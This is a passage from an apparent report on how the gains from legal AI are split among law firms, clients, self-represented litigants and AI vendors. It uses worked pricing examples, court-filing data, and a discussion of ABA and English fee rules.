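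In the first quarter of 2026, by contrast, demand grew more slowly at midsize firms than at the average Am Law 200 firm, according to Thomson Reuters, even though midsize firms had slowed their rate increases and the Am Law 100 had not. Thomson Reuters suggests that midsize firms were holding back on price to attract cost-conscious clients, and concludes that "it isn't working". Midsize firms' expenses were growing faster than the value of their work, and their projected profits were growing about half as fast as those of larger firms.

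One weak quarter does not cancel out the growth of late 2025, and if AI shortens each matter, a firm can win more matters and still work fewer hours. But the quarter is some evidence against the expectation that price differences would keep pulling work away from the top firms.

### Doing the work in-house

A company can also employ its own lawyers. Zhang and colleagues set out a simple rule for when that pays. Doing a category of work in-house has a fixed yearly cost, for people who know the area, systems and supervision, plus a cost for each piece of work. Sending the work out has only a price per piece. The company should do the work itself if

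yearly volume ≥ fixed cost / (outside price − in-house cost per piece)

Suppose a law firm charges a company $1,500 to review each supplier contract. An in-house team would cost $200,000 a year plus $500 per contract. It would save $1,000 per contract before the fixed cost, so it would break even at 200 contracts a year.

| | Fixed cost per year | In-house cost per contract | Law firm's price | Break-even volume |
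|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $500 | $1,500 | 200 |
| Only the client uses AI | $180,000 | $300 | $1,500 | 150 |
| The firm also uses AI and cuts its price by 30% | $180,000 | $300 | $1,050 | 240 |

*Illustrative figures.*

When only the client has AI, companies with 150 to 200 contracts a year start doing the work themselves. Once the law firm also has AI and passes its savings on to clients, some companies that already had an in-house team would do better to send the work back to a law firm. The break-even volume falls only if AI reduces the fixed cost of an in-house team by a larger percentage than it reduces the saving per contract from doing the work in-house. In the last row, the fixed cost falls by 10% but the saving per contract falls by 25%, so the break-even volume rises.

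Garicano's argument is strongest if AI mainly reduces the fixed cost of acquiring specialist knowledge. If AI could answer a company's questions about export controls without anyone on the staff knowing the subject, the fixed cost for that category might almost disappear. A small company could then handle its three export questions a year itself.

The client can gain from AI even if it moves no work in-house. Before AI, a company with 180 contracts a year would have paid $290,000 to handle them in-house, or about $1,611 each, so its law firm could charge up to that amount. With AI, the in-house cost falls to $234,000, or $1,300 each, and the firm has to cut its $1,500 price by at least $200 to keep the work. The company saves at least $36,000 a year because it could hire its own team, and a study that counted new legal departments would miss that gain.

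So far there is little sign of legal work moving in-house on a large scale in the United States. Zhang and colleagues used a large government survey to track where lawyers work. Among private-sector employees, a group that excludes law firm partners, the share of lawyers working outside the legal industry was 22.8% in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Most of the rise came between 2013 and 2016, and some of it may be due to a 2013 change in how the survey classified industries.

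The 29.0% figure is about three percentage points below what the trend of the 2010s would imply, but about two points above what the flatter trend of 2016 to 2022 would imply. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers, though that test measured AI use anywhere in a business, not specifically in its legal department.

Surveys and news reports, however, suggest that clients are doing more legal work themselves. In a 2025 survey by Harbor, a consultancy that works for legal departments, 65% had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had dropped from 58% to 37%. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that British companies are increasingly using their own lawyers and AI tools for legal work.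 *Law firms squeezed as in-house teams learn to do more with less* (Robbie, 2026) describes Australian legal departments taking on matters that once went automatically to law firms, and attributes this to tighter budgets and more complex business as well as AI.

Both kinds of evidence could be right. An in-house lawyer who reviews contracts twice as fast with AI can take over work from a law firm without the company hiring anyone, and that shift wouldn't show up in a count of lawyers. But a large shift should have reduced what companies bought from law firms. Zhang and colleagues find that law firms' revenue from business customers, adjusted for legal prices, was 5.5% above its earlier trend in 2025. Tariff disputes and restructuring that year could have hidden a modest shift, though probably not a large one.

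The employment figures also stop in 2024, before AI could do much legal work unaided. The best model's share of fully passed tasks rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October on Harvey's legal benchmark, and from 48% in July to 55% in October on Legal Research Bench. A general counsel who decided in 2024 that the tools weren't reliable enough has good reason to reconsider, and any effect on hiring would come after that.

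### Going without a lawyer

Individuals can represent themselves in court, though companies generally cannot do so in federal court. Self-representation is the most direct way for a client to capture the gains from AI, since no law firm takes part. It is also where a change since generative AI arrived is easiest to see.

Zhang and colleagues model the decision as a choice between hiring a lawyer, going alone and dropping the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 30% of the time and puts in $3,000 worth of effort writing the documents. If the claim is worth less than $10,000, dropping it is best. Between $10,000 and about $23,300, going alone is best, and above that the lawyer's higher chance of winning justifies the fee.

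If AI halves the effort to $1,500, the range widens in both directions, to between $5,000 and about $28,300. Someone with an $8,000 claim who would have dropped it now comes out $900 ahead on average, and no lawyer loses business. Someone with a $25,000 claim would have hired a lawyer and now goes alone. The lawyer loses a $10,000 fee, but the client is only $1,000 better off, because going alone lowers their expected winnings by $7,500 and takes $1,500 worth of effort.

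Self-representation has risen steeply. In 89 federal court districts, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It was 11.6% in fiscal 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose 86% in three years, from 22,234 to 41,377.

To separate AI from other causes, Zhang and colleagues compare these cases with petitions from prisoners in the same districts. Around nine in ten prisoners already file without a lawyer, and few have access to a chatbot. A backlog or a change in how a court records lawyers should affect both groups. Subtracting the change among prisoners from the change among everyone else removes the effect of such shared causes. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives a rise of 0.3 percentage points by 2023, 1.5 by 2024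 and 6.6 by 2025.

The two groups were already diverging before 2022, because the prisoners' share had been falling by about 0.2 points a year. Removing this earlier trend lowers the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points. The result does not depend on any single district, since leaving out each in turn gives estimates between 6.3 and 6.9 points.

The 6.6-point estimate is larger than the simple rise of 5.2 points, from 11.6% to 16.8%, mainly because self-representation fell among prisoners, the comparison group, over the same period. But in a separate set of case records, the share of prisoners who sued without a lawyer in 2025 was 1.7 points above its 2010 to 2022 average. The estimate therefore depends partly on which records are used to measure the comparison group.

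Prisoners also make an imperfect comparison because their rate is so close to 100%. If lawyers' fees rose sharply, many people outside prison might choose to represent themselves, but prisoners could hardly do so more often. The subtraction would then leave most of the effect of fees in the estimate, where it would look like an effect of AI. Zhang and colleagues also have no data on which litigants used AI. The rise follows the growth of ChatGPT, from roughly 40 million weekly users in fiscal 2023 to 490 million in 2025, but many other things changed over those years.

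The pattern across types of case is better evidence for AI:

| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–2022 average | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 |
| Other claims under statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | +4.5 |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 |
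| Social security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 |

The biggest increases in the table are in civil rights and other statutory cases, where a plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch and a chatbot can help most. Self-representation fell among Social Security claimants, who can usually find a representative whose fee the law caps. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the form is a single page and lawyers generally cannot appear. A general loss of trust in lawyers or shortage of money would not obviously produce this pattern.

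Most of the gain probably went to people who would otherwise have dropped their claims, since the figures show no sign of people abandoning lawyers in large numbers. Cases in which every party had a lawyer grew by 21% between 2022 and 2025, and households' price-adjusted spending on legal services was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025. AI does not explain the high level of spending, which had already jumped in 2021, before ChatGPT.

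The amounts are also small for now. A rise of 5.7 to 6.6 points on about 247,000 cases is roughly 14,000 to 16,000 cases a year. Even if each of those litigants would otherwise have paid a lawyer $10,000, the lost fees would be less than 0.1% of the Am Law 100's revenue. State courts hear far more civil cases than federal courts, so the national effect could be many times larger, but it would fall mostly on small firms that serve individuals.

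### New firms built around AI

Established firms may be slow to cut prices because a lower price also applies to the work they already have. Suppose a firm reviews 100 contracts a year at $1,500 each, and AI has reduced its cost to $500 per contract. Its annual profit is $100,000. If it cuts the price to $1,050, it needs 182 contracts to make the same profit. A new firm with the same costs has no existing profit to lose by charging $1,050, and it makes $550 on every contract it wins. New entrants could therefore do more to lower prices than competition among firms that are all doing well at the current price.

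Crosby, an American start-up, combines AI with its own lawyers to review commercial contracts and charges by the document. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court and charges £2 for a first reminder letter. A conventional solicitor could not open a file for £2, so many of Garfield's clients would presumably have written off the debt.

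How far these firms can go without lawyers depends on the task. Crosby helped create a benchmark for negotiating software contracts, and the best model scored 50% in June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. A firm selling such work has to pay lawyers to fix the other half. Garfield's work is much more standardised, but the regulator still required the firm to get the client's approval for each step and did not let the system propose case law. Neither firm has the track record that clients need to trust work they cannot judge. This is one reason to expect new firms to be hired for routine contracts and small debt claims well before billion-dollar lawsuits.

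American rules make entry harder. Most states follow a version of Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which bars non-lawyers from owning a share in a law firm or taking a share of its legal fees. A software company therefore cannot open a law firm in those states, and a law firm cannot sell shares to venture capitalists to fund an AI system. Arizona dropped the ban in 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners, and Utah has allowed them in a supervised trial, or regulatory sandbox. Elsewhere, entrepreneurs often set up two companies. Lawyers own the one that practises law, and investors own the other, which supplies it with technology and staff for a fee. The arrangement can work, but it adds legal costs, and the fee must not become a disguised share of the profits.

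A second set of rules forbids anyone without a licence from practising law. The definition of practising law varies by state, but it usually covers advising a particular person on what to do about their legal problem. A company can sell a blank will or a guide to eviction law without much risk, but if its software reads a tenant's lease and recommends a defence, a state regulator may treat that as unauthorized practice. Having a licensed lawyer approve each answer reduces the risk, but it also sets a minimum price. If the lawyer costs $300 an hour and needs ten minutes, the advice costs at least $50, however cheap the AI is.

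These rules protect clients as well as lawyers' incomes. Someone who follows bad advice on an eviction may lose their home. A licensed lawyer has insurance against such mistakes and can lose their licence. The rules are hardest to defend where the alternative to a lawyer is no advice at all, as it is for many people with small claims.

England and Wales are more open on both points. The Legal Services Act 2007 lets regulators license firms with outside owners. It reserves only six activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation, speaking for a client in most courts and some of the paperwork for property sales and probate. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice or draft a commercial contract for a fee, so a software company can do both without becoming a law firm. Garfield needed approval because it handles court claims.

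England's experience also suggests that open ownership rules alone do not lower prices at the top of the market. Outside investors have been able to own English law firms for more than a decade, yet the large international firms have pulled further ahead of the rest in profit per partner. Their clients could have gone elsewhere but mostly stayed. Open rules probably matter more for consumers and small businesses, who buy simpler work and care more about its price.

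Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, doubt that cheaper legal tasks will be enough to make legal services cheap. In the version published by Lawfare, a law and security site, Curl argues that judges still have to resolve disputes and lawyers still have to understand contracts, which limits how much AI can speed things up without weakening oversight. A new firm can draft a claim for a few pounds, but its client still has to wait for a judge to read it. Curl's possible reforms include regulatory sandboxes like Utah's, changes to how judges manage cases, and wider use of arbitration.

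## The case that AI vendors take the gains

A law firm that saves time with AI has to buy the AI from a vendor. If every firm needs the same tools and only a few vendors sell good ones, those vendors could raise their prices until they take most of the gain.

AI vendors could charge law firms heavily even if AI doesn't make the firms richer. Suppose a firm without AI would lose $100,000 a year in profit to rivals that have it. Once every firm has it, none has an advantage, competition has forced them to pass the savings on to clients, and each firm earns what it did before AI, before paying for the tool. Each would still pay up to $100,000 a year for the tool, because giving it up would cost that much in lost profit. A vendor with no competitors could charge every firm close to that amount and leave them all worse off than before AI.

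### Models, tools and databases

Model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general AI systems. Toolmakers such as Harvey and Legora adapt those systems for lawyers, adding security, document handling and ready-made procedures for common tasks. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own the large legal databases and now sell AI tools that search them. Money from one subscription can go to more than one of these types of company. Legora's software, for example, runs on a mix of models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Legora raises $550M to fuel U.S. expansion of AI agents* (2026).

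The most an AI vendor can charge depends on the firm's next-best option. Suppose one tool saves a lawyer 15 hours a month, a rival tool saves 14, and an hour is worth $300. If the rival costs $300 a month, the better tool can cost at most $600, even though it saves $4,500 worth of time. A vendor can charge much more only if it is hard to replace.

A vendor is harder to replace if it has data that nobody else has. Every legal AI tool needs access to the law, since even the best model on Legal Research Bench did badly without search tools. Court opinions are public, but the editorial material that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have built around them is difficult to copy. For example, KeyCite, a service in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, shows whether later courts have overruled a case.

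Thomson Reuters' prices give an idea of what this content is worth. Its full package, CoCounsel Legal, combines an AI assistant with Westlaw and a library of practice guides. CostBench's *All CoCounsel by Thomson Reuters Plans & Pricing* lists the package at $784 per lawyer a month on a one-year contract, a figure taken from the company's online price tool in October 2026. *CoCounsel Pricing*, by Spellbook, which sells a competing tool, puts the assistant alone at about $1,464 a month for five lawyers, or $293 each. That leaves about $491 per lawyer, or 63% of the package price, for the content. Lawyers were paying for much of this content long before generative AI, so most of that 63% is not a gain from AI.

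Switching costs also protect a vendor. If retraining a lawyer on a new tool takes five hours worth $300 each, the current vendor can charge $1,500 more per lawyer than an equally good rival over the life of a contract before the firm has a reason to leave. Over a three-year contract, that is only about $42 a month. But the cost of leaving grows as the tool takes over more of the firm's routines. In *We just raised another $550 million*, Junestrand (2026), Legora's chief executive, describes a plan to bring a firm's playbooks, training and approval steps into one system. He reports that daily users spend more than two hours a day in the product. A firm that has moved its procedures into such a system would have to rebuild them to leave.

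### By the seat, by use or by result

Most legal AI vendors have charged a fixed fee for each user, or "seat". Harvey still does, according to Law360's *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate*. Seat pricing is easy to budget for, but a firm pays as much for a lawyer who opens the tool once a week as for one who uses it all day.

Suppose a tool is worth $500, $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000 a month to four lawyers at a firm, or $5,000 in total. If each lawyer decides separately whether to buy, a vendor charging one price can earn at most $3,000, by selling three seats at $1,000 or two at $1,500. But if the vendor can make the firm buy all four seats or none, it can charge $1,200 each and collect $4,800. The firm still gains $200 a month, although the tool is worth less than $1,200 to two of its lawyers.

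Some vendors have required law firms to buy AI tools for all their lawyers. In Law360's *Law Firms Push Back On AI Vendors' All-Or-Nothing Pricing*, the technology chief of Porzio Bromberg & Newman recalls that in late 2024 Thomson Reuters would sell CoCounsel only for all of the firm's roughly 110 lawyers. Thomson Reuters later offered a partial rollout at a higher price with a multiyear commitment, and the firm balked. A partner at Hogan Lovells, which has about 2,800 lawyers, called firmwide pricing a "value mismatch" because a tool for drafting court motions is of little use to lawyers who work on deals. Harvey told Law360 that it does not require firmwide purchases.

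Charging by use solves the separate problem of covering the vendor's own costs. Claude Opus 4.8 cost roughly $3 an answer on Legal Research Bench. At that rate, a lawyer who asks ten hard questions every working day would use about $630 of AI a month. A flat fee low enough to attract light users would lose money on that lawyer. According to Grigoryan's *When AI becomes a line on the client's bill*, Legora began charging by use for its top product, Agent Pro, in June 2026 but kept a fixed fee for its lighter version.

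Junestrand presents this change as a way for vendors to get paid when customers get value. But consumption measures how much work the AI does, which may have little to do with how much time it saves. The customer is still charged when an agent spends an hour on a useless draft. On a fixed-fee matter, the law firm also bears the cost if the AI needs many attempts.

Pricing by result would tie the fee to the value each customer receives. In the four-lawyer example, a vendor that charged 80% of that value would collect $4,000, and all four lawyers would use the tool because each would pay less than it was worth to them. The vendor's income would also rise as the AI improved, without renegotiation.

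Charging by result is difficult because the vendor and the firm have to agree on how to measure it. A vendor can count the contracts its tool has reviewed, but Stripe's *Pricing models for legal AI companies* points out that a two-page non-disclosure agreement and a 200-page credit agreement are not the same unit of work. Charging per matter is similarly difficult because a deal that takes 18 months could count as one matter or several. If the fee were a share of the time saved, the firm would have a reason to understate the saving, just as it does when a client asks. These problems are smallest for routine work with a clear end point, such as reviewing standard supplier contracts.

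### What share do vendors take now?

Vendors do not publish what their tools save, so their share of the gain has to come from an estimate. This one rests on four assumptions:

- The firm pays the one-year CoCounsel Legal price of $784 a month, or $9,408 a year. That price applies to firms with up to ten lawyers, and larger firms negotiate their own.
- A lawyer bills 1,800 hours a year at $600, and the firm collects 85.6% of that, or about $924,000. The rate and the collection figure come from Thomson Reuters' data, as LawSites reports them. The hours are an assumption.
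- Half of those hours go on work like the tasks in the first Minnesota trial, and AI cuts them by 19%, the fall in total time in that trial. The saving is 171 hours a year.
- Extra checking takes no time, and better quality is worth nothing. The first assumption makes the vendor's share look too small and the second makes it look too large.

The subscription then costs about 1.0% of revenue per lawyer. At the large firms in the Chambers survey, which average $1.3 million to $1.6 million in revenue per lawyer, it would be 0.6% to 0.7%. For a small-town lawyer who brings in $360,000, it would be 2.6%.

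The vendor's share of the time saving depends on what a saved hour is worth to the firm. That could be the staff cost the firm avoids or the fee it earns by selling the hour to another client.

| Value of an hour | Value of 171 hours | Full package ($9,408) | AI assistant only ($3,514) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $192 (staff cost at the average firm) | $32,832 | 29% | 11% |
| $300 (staff cost in the earlier example) | $51,300 | 18% | 7% |
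| $600 (resold to another client) | $102,600 | 9% | 3% |

*The last two columns show the yearly price as a share of the value of the time saved.*

The assistant-only column is the better measure for a firm that already subscribed to Westlaw. The shares would double if the lawyer spent only a quarter of their time on such work. The vendor captures less than these shares because it has to pay for computing, staff and sales out of the price.

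Harvey's sales material implies a similar share. Macsweeny's *Harvey AI pricing* reports that the company's calculator for in-house teams assumes each person saves about 15 hours a month and shows a monthly price of about $325 per person for a team of 100. At $300 an hour, that price is 7% of the value of the time saved. Harvey's *ROI Calculator* describes its prices as examples only. The 15 hours are close to the 14 assumed here and to the 15.7 that ordinary law firm users estimated in a study by the research company RSGI, summarised in *Legal AI is embedding fast*. The heaviest users estimated 36.9 hours. All these savings are estimates rather than trial results.

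Some reported prices for Harvey are much higher. Macsweeny, who works for a competitor, cites a Reddit post in which a buyer at a 100-lawyer firm said Harvey first quoted $1,200 a month, or $2,400 with LexisNexis content, and later offered about $399. At $2,400, the vendor would take 56% of the saving if an hour is worth $300. But Bind Legal traces the $1,200 figure to a 2024 report that gave it as a price per year, and notes that Harvey has confirmed none of these numbers.

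Customers may pay much less than any of these prices. In October 2026 Legora had more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) and more than 140,000 users, according to *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about $1,430 per user a year, or $120 a month. If those users saved 171 hours each, Legora would be taking about 3% of the value of that time at $300 an hour. Many probably save less, because some have only just started and others seldom use the tool.

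Someone also has to pay the vendors' share. Thomson Reuters describes firms that pay for AI and then bill fewer hours as "effectively subsidizing client efficiency gains". For these firms, even a cheap tool adds to the loss from billing fewer hours.

### Revenue, funding and valuations

Vendors' revenue is growing quickly but is still small compared with their customers' revenue. Harvey reports more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 law firms (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly higher valuation. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* includes a comparison with Thomson Reuters.

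| Company | Yearly revenue | Recent growth | Valuation | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, September 2026 | Over $400 million | Roughly doubled in six months | $15.5 to $15.6 billion | About 39 |
| Legora, October 2026 | Over $200 million | Doubled in under six months | $8.8 billion | About 44 |
| Thomson Reuters, first half of 2026 | $7.7 billion | 5.4% in a year | $37 billion | About 4.8 |

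*Harvey's and Legora's revenue is recurring revenue. Thomson Reuters' covers all its businesses, including tax and news.*

Together Harvey and Legora take in about $600 million a year. If all of it came from the Am Law 100, it would be a third of one percent of those firms' revenue, but much of it comes from companies and from firms elsewhere.

Thomson Reuters's unique data and long-standing subscriptions should make it best placed to take the gains from AI. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 show steady growth but no sudden increase in pricing power. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that revenue rose 10% to $1,833 million, 88% of which was recurring. Revenue from legal professionals rose 9% to $788 million. Large American law firms' revenue grew 12.4% in the first half of the year, so the company does not seem to be taking a growing share of its customers' income, though the two growth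 figures cover different periods and customers.

Its profit margin fell slightly. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of past investments, was 35.5% of revenue, down from 35.8% a year earlier. Operating profit fell 22% to $402 million, mainly because the previous year's figure included a one-off gain from selling its stake in another business. Heavy spending on AI products could be hiding some pricing power, but a vendor already taking most of the productivity gain would probably have a rising margin.

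The case for vendor capture rests largely on valuations, which are forecasts. Investors who paid $550 million for about 3.5% of Harvey were betting on its future profits. To earn them 15% a year for five years, Harvey would have to end up worth about $31 billion. If buyers then valued it at 4.8 times revenue, the same multiple as Thomson Reuters, it would need revenue of $6.5 billion a year, about 16 times its current level. For comparison, Sacra's *Harvey at $150M ARR* (2025) estimates that Westlaw and LexisNexis together take in $5 billion a year from legal technology.

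Harvey could justify its valuation by taking a large share of lawyers' gains, but also by selling to many more customers at a low price each, or by expanding outside law. The investors could also be wrong. In August 2026 Legora was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation*). Two months later it settled for $8.8 billion, although its product was presumably just as useful as before.

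Colliander (2026), in *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder*, writes that legal AI valuations are rising faster than revenue, but Harvey's valuation rose 42% between March and September while its revenue roughly doubled. Law360's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research* (2026) reports that a handful of companies received an outsized share of the more than $1 billion invested in legal technology in the third quarter. Until vendors make a profit, some of that money pays for the tools, so investors may be subsidizing law firms and their clients.

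### Why competition holds prices down

Harvey and Legora sell similar products to many of the same firms. More than half of the 50 highest-grossing American law firms use Legora. If Harvey's "top 100" is the Am Law 100, at least six of those 50 must use both. A firm that already has two tools can drop one at renewal with little retraining, so neither vendor can raise its price much above the other's.

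Blank Rome, a firm with more than 750 lawyers, ran Harvey and CoCounsel side by side in 2025 so it could choose between them or keep both. It avoided long contracts because the tools were changing quickly. Thomson Reuters offers about 19% off for a three-year commitment, which is good value only if no better or cheaper tool appears in that time.

General-purpose AI tools also limit how much vendors can charge for specialised legal ones. Porzio Bromberg's technology chief was considering Perplexity, an AI search engine, only because it was cheap, at $40 per user a month, and doubted that it would suit every practice area. But in the October 2025 test by Vals AI, ChatGPT came within four points of all three specialised legal tools. A firm might pay extra for security and good document handling, but a few points of accuracy would not justify a very large price difference.

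Toolmakers have choices too, and can move much of their work elsewhere if a model developer raises its price. Junestrand writes that a better, cheaper model has arrived every few months, and that Legora sends each task to whichever model does it best. Harvey sends work to the cheapest model that can handle it well. Harvey's own model, Tenet, is a version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means that others can download and adapt it.

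Harvey's experience also suggests that an advantage in models does not last. Sacra reports that the company dropped one of its own models in 2025 because general reasoning models had caught up. A year later, Harvey was training models again. Junestrand concludes that when serious competitors all build on the same models, the difference lies in how well a system incorporates knowledge of a firm's work and whether partners trust it.

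When the price of an AI capability falls, a firm's bill may not, because the firm may use more of it. An agent that reads 200 documents and checks its own draft needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. The vendor's revenue can then rise while its share of the value falls, because the firm is also getting much more done.

Revenue per customer has been falling at both toolmakers. At Harvey it fell from about $150,000 a year in March 2026 to about $133,000 in September, and at Legora from roughly $100,000 when it had 1,000 customers to $83,000 in October. This is weak evidence of price cuts, because newer customers may be smaller. Junestrand says Legora does not lower its prices to close deals.

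### When vendors move into each other's business

Competition between toolmakers would matter less if model developers replaced them. According to *Legora set to triple valuation to $6bn with latest funding, reports say* (Coulter, 2026), Anthropic unsettled stock markets in early 2026 when it unveiled its own legal tool. Anthropic therefore competes with Legora while also supplying it.

Law firms should benefit at first if a model developer sells its own tool instead of supplying a toolmaker. Suppose the developer and the toolmaker each have no rivals, and their only cost is the fee the toolmaker pays the developer. Firms would take 1,000 seats if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar on the monthly price. The developer does best by charging the toolmaker $500 a seat, and the toolmaker then does best by charging firms $750. They sell 250 seats, and the developer earns $125,000 a month.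 If the developer sells the tool itself, it does best by charging $500, which sells 500 seats and earns it $250,000 a month. Firms pay a third less per seat because only one company adds a markup.

A developer that sells its own legal tool has a reason to charge rival toolmakers more for its model, or to give them the newest version late. If this eventually drove those toolmakers out of business, law firms would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Toolmakers can protect themselves by switching models as long as several developers offer ones of similar quality, so competition between developers matters more to law firms than the number of legal start-ups.

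Database owners and toolmakers are moving into model development. Thomson Reuters is talking to customers about commercial uses for its own language model, Thomson LLM, and Harvey plans to spend part of its new funding on training models. Some investors also have interests on more than one side of the market. Nvidia's venture arm invested in Legora, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Atlassian Invest in AI Legal Tech Startup Legora* (2026). Goldman Sachs, which wants its law firms to share their savings from AI, invested in Harvey through its alternatives arm.

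Vendors could also take a larger share by selling directly to law firms' clients. In-house legal departments made up more than 40% of Legora's new customers in the third quarter of 2026. Harvey tells such departments that the return on its software includes "reducing routine reliance on law firms". When a company and its law firm both subscribe, the vendor earns money from both for the same contract review. But the company can now do more of the work itself, which strengthens its position in negotiations with the firm. Clients therefore keep some of what law firms lose, while the vendor gets only the subscription price.

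Grigoryan, a consultant who advises law firms on technology, expects vendors eventually to go further and sell legal answers directly to clients. A client that sees "Legora" on its invoice every month may start to wonder why it pays a firm to operate the tool. Grigoryan gives no example of Legora selling answers this way. Legora does employ more than 150 former lawyers, whom it calls legal engineers, but they work inside its customers' teams, and the law firm still advises the client. American limits on who may own a law firm or practise law would also make direct sales harder, though start-ups built around AI have found ways to sell legal work.

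Revenue-sharing, in which a vendor takes a percentage of the fees a law firm earns with its tool, would come closest to pricing by result. In the documented deals, law firms instead buy, build or invest in technology companies. *Clients Are Demanding AI and Savings* (Brown, 2025) describes three. Cleary Gottlieb bought Springbok AI to build tools for its own lawyers. Wilson Sonsini sold SixFifty, a subsidiary that automates employment law compliance, for a reported $70 million to $85 million, so the vendor's gain went to the law firm. Norton Rose invested in NMBL Technologies, hoping to sell NMBL's workflow tool to clients, and the two ended up in court. NMBL accuses the firm of breaking its promises and hindering sales, while the firm argues that clients weren't interested.

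Most American states ban lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers, which would make it harder for AI vendors to take a share of law firms' revenue. A vendor can charge a firm $50 for each contract reviewed, but charging 10% of the firm's fee for the same review could break that rule.

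## How rules on lawyers' fees change the split

Law firms and clients cannot always divide a time saving as they please. Professional rules limit what a lawyer may charge, courts decide how much of the winner's legal bill the loser pays, and some governments set the fee. Most of these rules are older than generative AI, and they differ widely in how much weight they give to the hours worked. The 20-hour matter from earlier shows how much this affects the split. It costs the client $12,000 at $600 an hour, and staff cost the firm $300 an hour. AI cuts the work to 14 hours, using a tool that costs $200.

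### What a lawyer may bill by the hour

Most American states model their rule for lawyers' fees on Rule 1.5 of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.5 forbids unreasonable fees and lists eight factors for judging whether a fee is reasonable, including the time, labor and skill required, the usual local price and the result. It has no formula for weighing the factors.

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the association's rules to generative AI. The opinion is advice and does not bind state bars or courts, though they often follow the committee. Under the opinion, a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for time spent. If it takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the facts for a pleading, the lawyer may bill those 15 minutes plus the time spent checking the draft, but not the hours that drafting used to take.

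In the example, the firm has to bill 14 hours, so the client pays $8,400 and gains $3,600. North Carolina's state bar reached the same conclusion in 2024 and added that lawyers can still benefit from AI by doing more work for more clients. This is the case where the firm resells its six freed hours and loses only the $200 it paid for the tool.

The rule is much weaker on rates. A firm can tell its clients that its rate is going up from $600 to $743, bill 14 hours honestly and earn what it earned before. The new rate has to be reasonable too, but the usual test is what similar lawyers charge, so an increase that many firms make at about the same time will probably pass. The client therefore gets the saving on matters where the rate is already agreed, while the split on later matters depends on bargaining.

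### Billing clients for tools and training

Who pays the $200 for the tool depends partly on how the vendor charges for it. Opinion 512 applies a distinction the ABA drew in 1993 between overhead, which a firm must cover from its fees, and expenses for a particular client, which it may pass on at cost. Software a firm provides for general use, such as a grammar checker in its word processor, is overhead. If a vendor charges the firm each time it uses a tool, and the firm uses it to review thousands of contracts for one client, the firm can ordinarily bill that client for the actual charge. A firm that builds its own tool can agree with the client in advance on a price for using it.

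If the client in the example pays for the tool, its gain falls from $3,600 to $3,400 and the firm's loss shrinks from $2,000 to $1,800. Firms therefore have a reason to prefer usage-based pricing, such as the kind Legora introduced in 2026, because they can pass on a metered charge more easily than a monthly fee per lawyer. Clients may then pay for tools that firms would otherwise treat as overhead.

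Because lawyers have a duty to be competent, Opinion 512 bars them from billing a client for learning a tool they will use regularly, unless the client asks for that particular tool and agrees to pay for the learning. Five hours of training would cost the firm in the example $1,500. The $1,600 gain on a single fixed-fee matter would cover that, but at an unchanged hourly rate the firm has no gain to cover it, even if it resells every freed hour.

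An English court has made a losing party pay for its opponents' AI. Lee (2026), in *AI and Legal Costs*, describes two tenants in their seventies who could neither get legal aid nor afford a lawyer. They borrowed money from a relative and paid £124 a month for a year for an AI legal research tool, which they used to challenge a possession order. They won their appeal, which depended on whether their housing association could use an electricity charge to recover the cost of communal facilities. In November 2026 the High Court let them recover the full £1,488, though it substantially reduced their claim for their own time. The tenants had bought the subscription just for this case, so it was more like a per-use expense than a law firm's overhead.

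### Can a lawyer keep the same fixed fee?

The most disputed part of Opinion 512 concerns fixed fees. The committee wrote that if AI lets a lawyer finish much more quickly, it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as for work done without AI. It reasoned that a fee for little or no work is unreasonable, and cited a Maryland case in which a lawyer charged $1,000 and did almost nothing. The case is weak support for a rule about efficient work, because the Maryland client received hardly any service, whereas a client whose lawyer uses AI gets the finished document.

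The opinion also leaves open how far the fee should fall. If it should fall in proportion to the time spent, the fixed fee in the example becomes $8,400 and the firm loses $2,000, as it does under hourly billing. If the firm only has to pass on its cost saving, the fee becomes $10,400 and the firm breaks even. Either way, the firm gains nothing from buying the tool unless the tool helps it win more work or keep up with rivals.

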